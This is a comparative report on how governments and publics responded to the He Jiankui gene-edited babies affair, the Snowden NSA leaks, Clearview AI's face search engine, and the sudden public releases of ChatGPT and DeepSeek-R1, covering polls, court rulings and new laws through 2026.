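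He Jiankui spoke at the summit on 28 November, with more than a million people watching online. He began with an apology, apparently for the leak, and then disclosed that a second woman was pregnant. Henry T. Greely, a Stanford law professor who watched the session, recalls in a book extract that he was at first impressed by He Jiankui's sincerity but then decided that he was "well out of his depth" (*Henry T Greely on He Jiankui’s CRISPR babies*, 2021). David Baltimore, the Nobel laureate who chaired the organising committee, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". He Jiankui returned to Shenzhen straight after the talk. The next day the Chinese government ordered his team to stop work (*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018).

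Within eight weeks, on 21 January 2019, investigators from Guangdong province announced that He had used a fake ethics certificate, raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). His university dismissed him the same day. Cohen points out that the announcement included no evidence and did not name the investigators, so outsiders could not tell how far it served to protect the university, the hospital and local officials.

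The 2003 guidelines prohibited what He had done but set no penalty, and the criminal law did not mention gene-edited babies (Library of Congress, 2018), so prosecutors needed another charge. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence. Xinhua's *Three sentenced in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports a sentence of three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter terms, one of them suspended. The court also confirmed that a third child had been born. All three men pleaded guilty, but the trial was closed to the public, so the verdict added little that anyone could check.

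### New laws, and little attention to them

China's legislature moved quickly because it was already considering suitable bills. A draft section on personal rights for a new civil code had come out in August 2018, three months before the scandal. In April 2019 legislators discussed a version with added rules on research involving human genes and embryos, as Caixin Global's *Lawmakers Mull Tighter Controls on Human DNA Experiments* (2019) reported. The code, passed in May 2020, requires such research to follow the law and forbids it from endangering health, violating ethical standards or harming the public interest.

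China amended its criminal law on 26 December 2020, 25 months after the disclosure. The amendment, which took effect on 1 March 2021, made it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, it also covered unrelated matters such as insults to Communist Party martyrs. Zou and colleagues judge the response fast, but they find that three agencies still have overlapping responsibilities and that the government had not revised its 2001 rules for fertility clinics in more than twenty years.

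Searches for He's name on Baidu, China's main search engine, peaked on 28 November 2018, the day of his talk. They rose again when Guangdong announced its findings in January 2019 and when the court sentenced him that December. A smaller rise came in April 2022, when he left prison. None of the four peaks coincided with the civil code or the criminal amendment. Chinese officials did not need the public's interest to complete these reforms, although Anthony Downs's attention cycle would predict that reform stalls once the public loses interest. The officials had been embarrassed abroad, which may have been enough to make them act.

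Commenters on Weibo, a Chinese social network, were interested in more than He himself. Under posts by official news outlets, they asked how much the parents had understood, whether the law was strong enough and what the affair meant for China's international standing. These comments are an imperfect sample because of censorship. A year after the births, anyone who used the messaging service WeChat to share an article about what had become of the twins received a takedown notice.

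Ordinary users were also less united than the scientists. Ni and colleagues compared several platforms in 2022 and found many comments in favour of the experiment, often from people who hoped gene editing would cure diseases. Support was more prominent on YouTube and Reddit than on Twitter and Weibo, and more common on Weibo than on Twitter.

### Why there is no global ban

Feng Zhang of MIT, another pioneer of CRISPR, called for a moratorium within a day of the news. In March 2019 he joined Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others in publishing a fuller proposal in *Nature*. Each country would pledge to allow no pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. It would then decide for itself, after public notice and debate. The signatories included Paul Berg, who had asked for a halt to recombinant DNA research before Asilomar.

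The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had already said in their closing statement that the risks were too great to permit trials "at this time", but that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Critics thought this was a strange moment to plan the next trial. The organisers reasoned that some families had no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child, and that a ban might be hard to lift once passed.

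Most later expert bodies took the summit's position. The World Health Organization set up an advisory committee of 18 members in December 2018. Early on, the committee proposed an international registry of gene-editing experiments and that journals refuse papers on unregistered trials. Its final report in 2021 recommended common principles and better oversight, but these recommendations were not binding. In 2020, a commission convened by the American and British academies set out the conditions under which a first trial might proceed. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

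A treaty would also have added less than the outcry suggested. According to a 2020 survey of 96 countries cited by Zou and colleagues, 70 had clear policies against making edited babies and none allowed it. A binding European convention of 1997 already prohibited heritable genetic changes, though several large countries, including Britain and Germany, never joined it. Cloning was a discouraging precedent. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but negotiations at the United Nations broke down over whether to ban cloning embryos for research too, and ended in 2005 with a nonbinding declaration. Gene editing posed a similar problem, because governments that agreed about He Jiankui's experiment disagreed about embryo research and about what they might want to permit later.

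Alta Charo, a bioethicist who worked on the National Academies report, raised a different objection. She asked whether He would have stopped because a committee had called for a moratorium. Given what the court found about his methods, he probably wouldn't have, but a moratorium might have affected the sixty people who knew. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who tried to talk He out of the experiment, said afterwards that "people weren't clear what to do". Someone who learns of a clear breach of an international rule has a better reason to report it, and a better idea of where, than someone who hears a colleague describe a plan that an eminent committee has said might be acceptable one day.

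### What the polls show

Before the disclosure, majorities in several countries accepted embryo editing for medical purposes. In the poll that He commissioned and Sun Yat-sen University carried out, more than 60% of 4,700 Chinese respondents favoured legalising edited children to treat or prevent disease. He had an obvious interest in that result, but American figures were similar. In a Pew survey in spring 2018, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the child would otherwise have at birth, and 60% to lower the risk of a disease later in life, which was He's stated purpose. Only 19% approved of editing genes to make a baby more intelligent.

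The scandal did not noticeably reduce this support. In December 2018, weeks after the news, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about seven in ten Americans favoured using gene editing to prevent a fatal inherited disease, and about as many opposed using it to change traits such as intelligence or height. Pew surveyed people in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020. A median of 70% approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth, yet a median of 63% called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so many people evidently wanted the treatment but disliked the research needed to develop it.

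These polls used different questions and samples, and they cannot isolate the effect of He's announcement. They could have missed a fall in support of a few points. Only an experiment can test whether a scandal in one country changes opinion in another, and researchers have since run one. But the polls do rule out a general revolt against embryo editing. People seem to have condemned He himself and his secret use of it on healthy embryos.

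### Rogue scientist or product of his field

Chinese investigators put most of the blame on He Jiankui, although they said that others involved would be punished too, and a *Nature* editorial accused him of going "rogue". Much of the evidence supports this view. He used a forged certificate and substitute blood donors, which he would not have needed if the rules had been as loose as some foreign critics supposed. Greely (2019) calls the affair a fiasco for several reasons, including the imbalance of risk and benefit, doubtful consent, apparent fraud and secrecy, and in a later book he describes the experiment as "criminally reckless". Greely nonetheless argues in *The Ethics And Potential Of Editing Humans* that governments could regulate heritable editing without banning it, and he objects mainly to how and when the experiment was done.

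Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University and William Hurlbut's son, thinks the "rogue" label is too convenient. In his view, the leaders of the field helped to produce He by following the Asilomar model, in which a small group, mostly scientists, decides how society should regulate science, and then by writing criteria too vague to stop anyone. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, remarked that He "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". Richard Hynes of MIT, a co-author of the National Academies report, replied that it was "straining the facts" to read the report as permission. Its conditions included a serious disease and the absence of reasonable alternatives, and He's trial met neither condition.

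Hynes is right about the text, but Hurlbut has a point about how people read it. At dinner with the summit's organisers, Charo asked He whether he understood the principles in the report. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. He was ambitious, and the famous scientists around him objected in private or not at all. He may have been lying, but it is at least as likely that he took their silence for a kind of permission.

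Church also finds it inconceivable that the Chinese government did not know, since it has powers of surveillance and the experiment was not especially secret. Neither point shows that officials knew. The evidence about local officials is slightly better. He Jiankui mentioned in a text message that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to the scientist identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. The official did not reply to Cohen's questions.

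### Embryo editing in 2026

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and opened a new laboratory to work on gene therapies for rare diseases, although the China Daily (2020) had reported that he was banned for life from research in his field. China has kept its prohibition on heritable editing. Its national guidelines of July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible, but they also list conditions for considering it, including safety and "a broad social consensus". Zou and colleagues read the guidelines as friendlier to innovation than earlier policies. In May 2024, South Africa had issued guidelines that were more encouraging than those of other countries.

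The techniques have improved. Base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, avoids some of the damage CRISPR can do, and a Cambridge laboratory is testing it on embryos. In June 2026 scientists reported edits to human embryos at the single-cell stage, and others worried that the work would encourage attempts at pregnancy (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The medical case for editing embryos has also grown stronger. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that more patients are receiving gene-editing treatments for inherited diseases but can still pass the faulty genes to their children.

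Companies have begun to pursue heritable editing openly. In October 2025, Preventive, an American start-up, announced about $30 million for research on it. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes, and that its founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits for embryos would outweigh the risks. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for gene therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium. They have a commercial reason for caution, since another scandal could damage the treatments their members already sell.

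The companies have announced their aims before any birth, so their opponents have time to stop them. But in the United States the main obstacle is still the spending clause that Congress passed after the Guangzhou experiment of 2015, which lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget.

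## Surveillance exposed by leaks and reporters: the NSA programmes and Clearview AI

Unlike He Jiankui, who meant to announce his experiment, the US National Security Agency (NSA) did not intend to tell Americans that it collected records of most of their phone calls. Clearview AI, a small New York company, avoided telling people that it had copied their photographs into a search engine for the police. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the NSA's programmes in June 2013, and a newspaper reporter exposed Clearview in January 2020. By then officials relied on both tools in their daily work, so governments had to decide whether to take them away from their own employees.

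### What Snowden disclosed

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian revealed that a secret court had ordered the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. More articles followed within days, and the government confirmed two programmes, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board is an independent federal agency, and its chairman had taken office a week before the leak.

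Under the first programme, the NSA collected records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst who suspected that a phone number was linked to terrorism could look up everyone it had been in contact with, then those people's contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, renewed permission for the programme about every ninety days.

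The second programme, authorised by Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, does collect the content of messages. The NSA selects a foreigner believed to be abroad and gives that person's email address or phone number to an American provider, such as Google or Microsoft, which must hand over the communications. The court approves general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. The NSA also collects messages that Americans send to a target. Early reports called this programme PRISM, though the board says PRISM is the database.

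A fair number of people lawfully knew about the phone programme before it was leaked. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the secret court first approved the programme in May 2006 but did not write an opinion explaining why it was legal until August 2013, after the leak. Intelligence officials sent Congress classified reports on bulk collection in 2009 and 2011, when parts of the Patriot Act were up for renewal. (beSpacific lists both reports among the documents the government later declassified.) In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass the report on to other members, so some of them voted without seeing it.

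Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they discovered how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." After the leak, officials could truthfully say that judges and legislators had overseen the phone programme, but that oversight had been secret, and a senior official had misled the public about the programme. According to the law firm Hunton, the oversight board concluded in January 2014 that the programme had no valid legal basis. Two of its five members disagreed.

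### Approval and distrust

The first polls gave conflicting results. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) found a 15-point margin in favour of the phone programme. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* points out that CBS found a 20-point margin against the programme and Gallup a 16-point margin against government surveillance. Pew had told respondents that the NSA obtained "secret court orders" and was trying to investigate terrorism. Pew's series is the best record of how opinion changed, because it repeated the same question from mid-June.

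| Date of Pew survey | Question | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–9 June 2013 | Is it acceptable for the NSA to get secret court orders to track millions of Americans' calls to investigate terrorism? | 56% | 41% |
| 6–9 June 2013 | Should the government be able to monitor everyone's email and online activity if officials say this might prevent attacks? | 45% | 52% |
| 12–16 June 2013 | Do you approve or disapprove of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism? | 48% | 47% |
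| 17–21 July 2013 | Same question | 50% | 44% |
| 15–19 January 2014 | Same question | 40% | 53% |

Many people both approved of the NSA's data collection and disliked it. In Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013), 63% said they would feel their privacy had been violated if they knew the government had their data. A month later, the center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* reported that 56% thought the courts set inadequate limits and 70% believed the government used the data for more than fighting terrorism. Even among people who thought officials had read or listened to their communications, 40% approved of the collection.

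Trust in the government of the day explains part of this. When Gallup asked a similar question in 2006, under George W. Bush, 77% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said they would feel violated. In 2013, under Barack Obama, 53% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so.

In July 2013, Pew also tested the effect of wording by giving different groups, from a sample of 2,002 adults, different descriptions of a surveillance programme. Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. The most favourable description, which covered only data such as times and phone numbers, drew 41% support, and the least favourable drew 16%. Every version had more opponents than supporters, yet half of Americans approved of the real programme in another survey that month. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) suggests this may be because the experiment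 asked about something the government might do, while the other survey asked about something it was already doing. If so, a programme gains some approval simply because it already exists, but this is only weak evidence because the two surveys were separate and worded differently.

Public opinion turned slowly against the NSA's data collection as newspapers continued to publish Snowden's documents. Obama announced changes on 17 January 2014, but Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) found that half of Americans had heard nothing about the changes. By then a majority disapproved of the collection, although 56% of Americans wanted the government to prosecute Snowden.

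### Judges, legislators and companies

In July 2013 the House of Representatives narrowly rejected an amendment to curb the phone programme. Congress did not change the law until it had to, in 2015, when the section of the Patriot Act that the NSA relied on was due to expire on 1 June. On 7 May that year a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection. The section allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges did not accept that everybody's calls were relevant. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and they let it continue while Congress debated.

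Obama signed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015, almost exactly two years after the first article. Under the act, the phone companies would keep the records, and the government would need a court order to get the call records of a particular suspect and that suspect's contacts. Collection was narrower but still large. Orders covering 40 targets brought in more than 500 million records in 2017. The NSA then found that it had received records it had no right to, deleted three years' worth of records and stopped using the system. The authority lapsed in March 2020.

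Foreigners could not vote for Congress, but some challenged the surveillance through European regulators and courts. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. In October 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement under which thousands of companies moved personal data to the United States. It struck down the replacement in 2020, and a third arrangement followed in 2023. The US government added safeguards for Europeans each time, but American surveillance law changed much less than the agreements did.

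Companies reacted faster than legislators or judges. When the Washington Post reported in October 2013 that the NSA was tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, both companies hurried to encrypt them. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that it could not unlock them, and in 2016 WhatsApp extended end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo, to a billion users. A court can order a provider to hand over only what it has. But encryption does not remove records of who contacted whom, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) infers that agencies can still demand photographs and backups if the provider holds the keys.

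### Britain writes its powers down

Snowden's documents also showed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was copying huge amounts of traffic from undersea cables. In February 2015 a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ's access to data collected by the NSA had been unlawful until December 2014 because the rules governing that access were secret. The government had fixed the problem by describing the rules during the case.

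The Investigatory Powers Act of November 2016 did the same thing on a larger scale. It gave the agencies explicit authority to intercept communications in bulk, collect communications records in bulk, hack large numbers of devices and hold databases about people who were mostly of no interest to them. A judge now had to approve a minister's warrant. The Act also created a new power to make internet companies keep records, for up to a year, of the services each customer had connected to.

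Exposure left the British agencies with firmer powers than they had before. Critics who regarded this as a reward for breaking the law oversimplified, because the judges' role was a real gain and David Anderson, the lawyer who reviewed the bulk powers for Parliament, found a proven case for most of them.

### Section 702 since the leak

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The last renewal was for two years and included 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). The main dispute is over the FBI's ability to search the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Collection has grown from about 89,000 targets in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025,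 according to government reports.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) notes that this had never happened before. Privacy-minded Republicans wanted a warrant requirement, and Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from the mortgage business, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

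The surveillance nevertheless continued. The secret court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals remain valid until they expire. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that the urgency faded quickly, with one congressman telling the publication, "It's not really dark." The approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

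Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the surveillance power before the new Congress meets in January. Wyden, still in the Senate thirteen years after the leak, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of mid-November, the negotiators had not decided whether to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. Even a warrant rule would protect only Americans, because the law is meant to target foreigners.

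### A search engine for faces

Hoan Ton-That, a programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to the mayor of New York, founded Clearview AI in 2017. Their software scraped (automatically copied) photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites. It converted each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produced similar lists. A police officer could upload a photograph of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from, which often gave the person's name. Big technology companies could have built such a tool earlier. Google's chairman said in 2011 that the company had held one back because people could use it in a very bad way.

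Kashmir Hill of the New York Times disclosed Clearview AI's existence on 18 January 2020, after a researcher found the company mentioned in documents a police department had released. Clearview had at first ignored her. When she asked officers to run her photograph through its system, company representatives rang them to ask whether they were talking to the media. Clearview told her it had more than three billion images and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its system in the previous year. Some officers had signed up for free trials, so their superiors did not always know they were using it.

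Within a week, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using Clearview. Google, Facebook and other companies demanded that it stop scraping their sites, but Clearview still had the photographs it had already collected.

### Fines without payment

European privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in several countries, as Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Regulators also ordered Clearview to delete data on their countries' residents.

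With a British fine of £7.5 million, the total comes to roughly €100 million. Clearview seems to have paid little or none of it. The company has no European office or assets to seize and maintains that European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group that Schrems founded, said that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions, and it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), also judges that Europe's attempt to enforce its privacy law against Clearview is going badly.

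Clearview has contested the British fine in court. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police forces, a higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025, and the Court of Appeal took up the case in October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argues that serving foreign police does not exempt the company, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). Clearview argues that its product does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

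American law was more effective, but only in part. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect face measurements, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide and not to serve Illinois police for five years. A separate class action led to a settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company's future value instead of cash. A federal appeals court rejected that settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* quotes the judges calling the benefits "meager", and Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports their view that the deal largely preserved the lawyers' chance of a large payment.

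Meanwhile, American police kept using the system. Ton-That told the BBC in 2023 that they had run nearly a million searches. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, is now a customer, and Techdirt describes the agency as "throwing money at" the company.

### What official users could keep

Once officials depend on a tool, exposure may lead to rules for it rather than its removal. Section 702, the British bulk powers and American police use of Clearview all fit this pattern. Clearview's private customers, who had no comparable claim to need it, lost access.

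The NSA had used bulk phone records for more than a decade and defended them strongly, yet it lost the bulk collection and then the programme that replaced it. The oversight board had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Defenders of Section 702, by contrast, could cite results, and the government says it contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Agencies seem to keep the programmes they can show to be useful, at least to the legislators who see the evidence.

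Clearview's record abroad is another exception. The company left Canada in July 2020, while the privacy commissioners were investigating it, and lost the national police as a customer. In 2021 Sweden's data regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. These regulators had authority over the police forces, whereas the authorities in Rome and Paris were trying to collect money from a company in New York.

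A few famous cases cannot establish how often disclosure leads to regulation rather than removal, and it would be easy to miss a tool that an agency quietly dropped after a week of bad press.

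## AI released to everyone without warning: ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released a chatbot called ChatGPT on a public website. Clearview had offered its search engine quietly to the police, but people in most countries could ask ChatGPT a question and get a fluent answer for free. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at step-by-step reasoning, and let anyone download it. Neither company hid its product from its users, but most people and most governments first encountered both products when they were already finished, with no chance to object beforehand.

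### Published methods and a surprised public

Little about ChatGPT was technically new. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions, and said both were trained with the same methods on slightly different data. Human trainers first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well. The launch post cites a 2020 paper on this technique, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

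ChatGPT's underlying model, part of the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI had not previously announced that series, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022), so even specialists did not know everything. But programmers could already use a close relative, davinci-003, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered alongside the chatbot.

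ChatGPT surprised people mostly because they could try it themselves. People who read about earlier models had to take their abilities on trust, but anyone with a browser could ask ChatGPT to write a cover letter and then shorten it. OpenAI seems to have been surprised too. It had called the release a "research preview", meant to collect feedback. According to a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), OpenAI later told the court that it had introduced a paid version in February 2023 because the service was unexpectedly popular.

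Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had a million users within about five days. The better-known figure, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is an estimate the bank UBS made from Similarweb's web traffic data, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS put the first month at 57 million, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*. Traffic data are a rough guide to the number of people, and OpenAI first gave a comparable figure, 100 million weekly users, in November 2023. But even if UBS had overestimated by half, tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT before any Western government had acted.

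### Italy's order and the fine that failed

Italy was the first Western country to act, and it used an existing privacy law. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users in response, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records, although the order is usually called a ban on ChatGPT.

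On 11 April the regulator agreed to lift the restriction if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April. OpenAI gave users more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training, and it added an age check. The service returned on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

The Italian regulator, the Garante, continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports the Garante's main finding, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. However, when a company has its European base in one EU country, that country's regulator leads cross-border cases, and the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base in February 2024. The Rome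 court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish regulator.

PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) points out that the judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, so that question is still open. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one European fine over generative AI, which was later overturned.

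The temporary order achieved more in four weeks than the fine did. It worked because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. Clearview, which the same regulator had also fined, had no Italian business to lose.

### How the EU rewrote its AI Act

The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021 that would regulate systems by their use, with strict duties for software that screened job applicants and almost none for spam filters. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because people could use it for nearly anything. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, March 2023) described the chatbot as sending European rule-makers "back to the drawing board".

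The EU was working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, so that account is only partly right. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others had warned in August 2021 about the gap. The governments that chaired the EU's Council took up the problem that November and through 2022. In the summer of 2022, according to Time, Google was lobbying against duties for such systems, which it called "purpose neutral". The Council adopted its position, with a new section on general-purpose AI, on 6 December 2022, as *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes. Member states cannot have negotiated that section in the six days since ChatGPT's release. The dates therefore support Uuk, though he helped to shape the provisions and has an interest in defending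 them.

ChatGPT did change how urgent the problem seemed and how far the law went. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who had wanted to cover such models earlier, said it had revealed a "blind spot", according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for the models underlying chatbots. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November (GZERO Media, *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, 2023). Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

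Under the final law, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

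### China's interim measures

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build their own versions, and the search company Baidu presented one in March 2023. On 11 April the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules (translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The draft made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and their chatbots' output, which no developer could have guaranteed.

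The regulator and six other agencies softened the text before it took effect on 15 August. The final version applied only to services offered to the public in China and gave "equal importance to development and security", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). Content still had to respect "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion had to undergo a security assessment and file details with the regulator.

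China had binding rules in under nine months partly because its regulator had recent experience. The regulator had issued rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The interim measures still apply. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026).

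### Washington and Bletchley

In the United States, Congress held hearings but did not legislate. On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened one by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by a computer clone of his voice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and the main witness, proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. As often happens after a surprise, the developer was among the few with a proposal ready. Critics suspected that licences would mainly protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

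President Joe Biden acted without Congress. His executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used by then. A later president can cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

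Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the EU, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. They also agreed to cooperate, though the declaration was not binding. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes to test models, but both dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

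| Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian order on user data | 30 March 2023 | 4 | Lifted in April 2023; later fine annulled |
| Chinese interim measures | 15 August 2023 | 8½ | In force |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 11 | Never binding |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |

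### The pause letter and the polls

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter pointed out that society had held back from other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. It also raised the question of legitimacy, saying that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

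No major laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter. The laboratories were competing for customers, and most of the people who signed the letter did not run them. Elon Musk, who signed it, started an AI company that year. In the 1970s, by contrast, Paul Berg and his colleagues had called for a halt to recombinant DNA research that included their own experiments.

In a YouGov poll in early April 2023, about seven in ten Americans supported a pause in AI development, and only about one in eight opposed it. But respondents gave up nothing by expressing support, and the question named no product that they would have to stop using.

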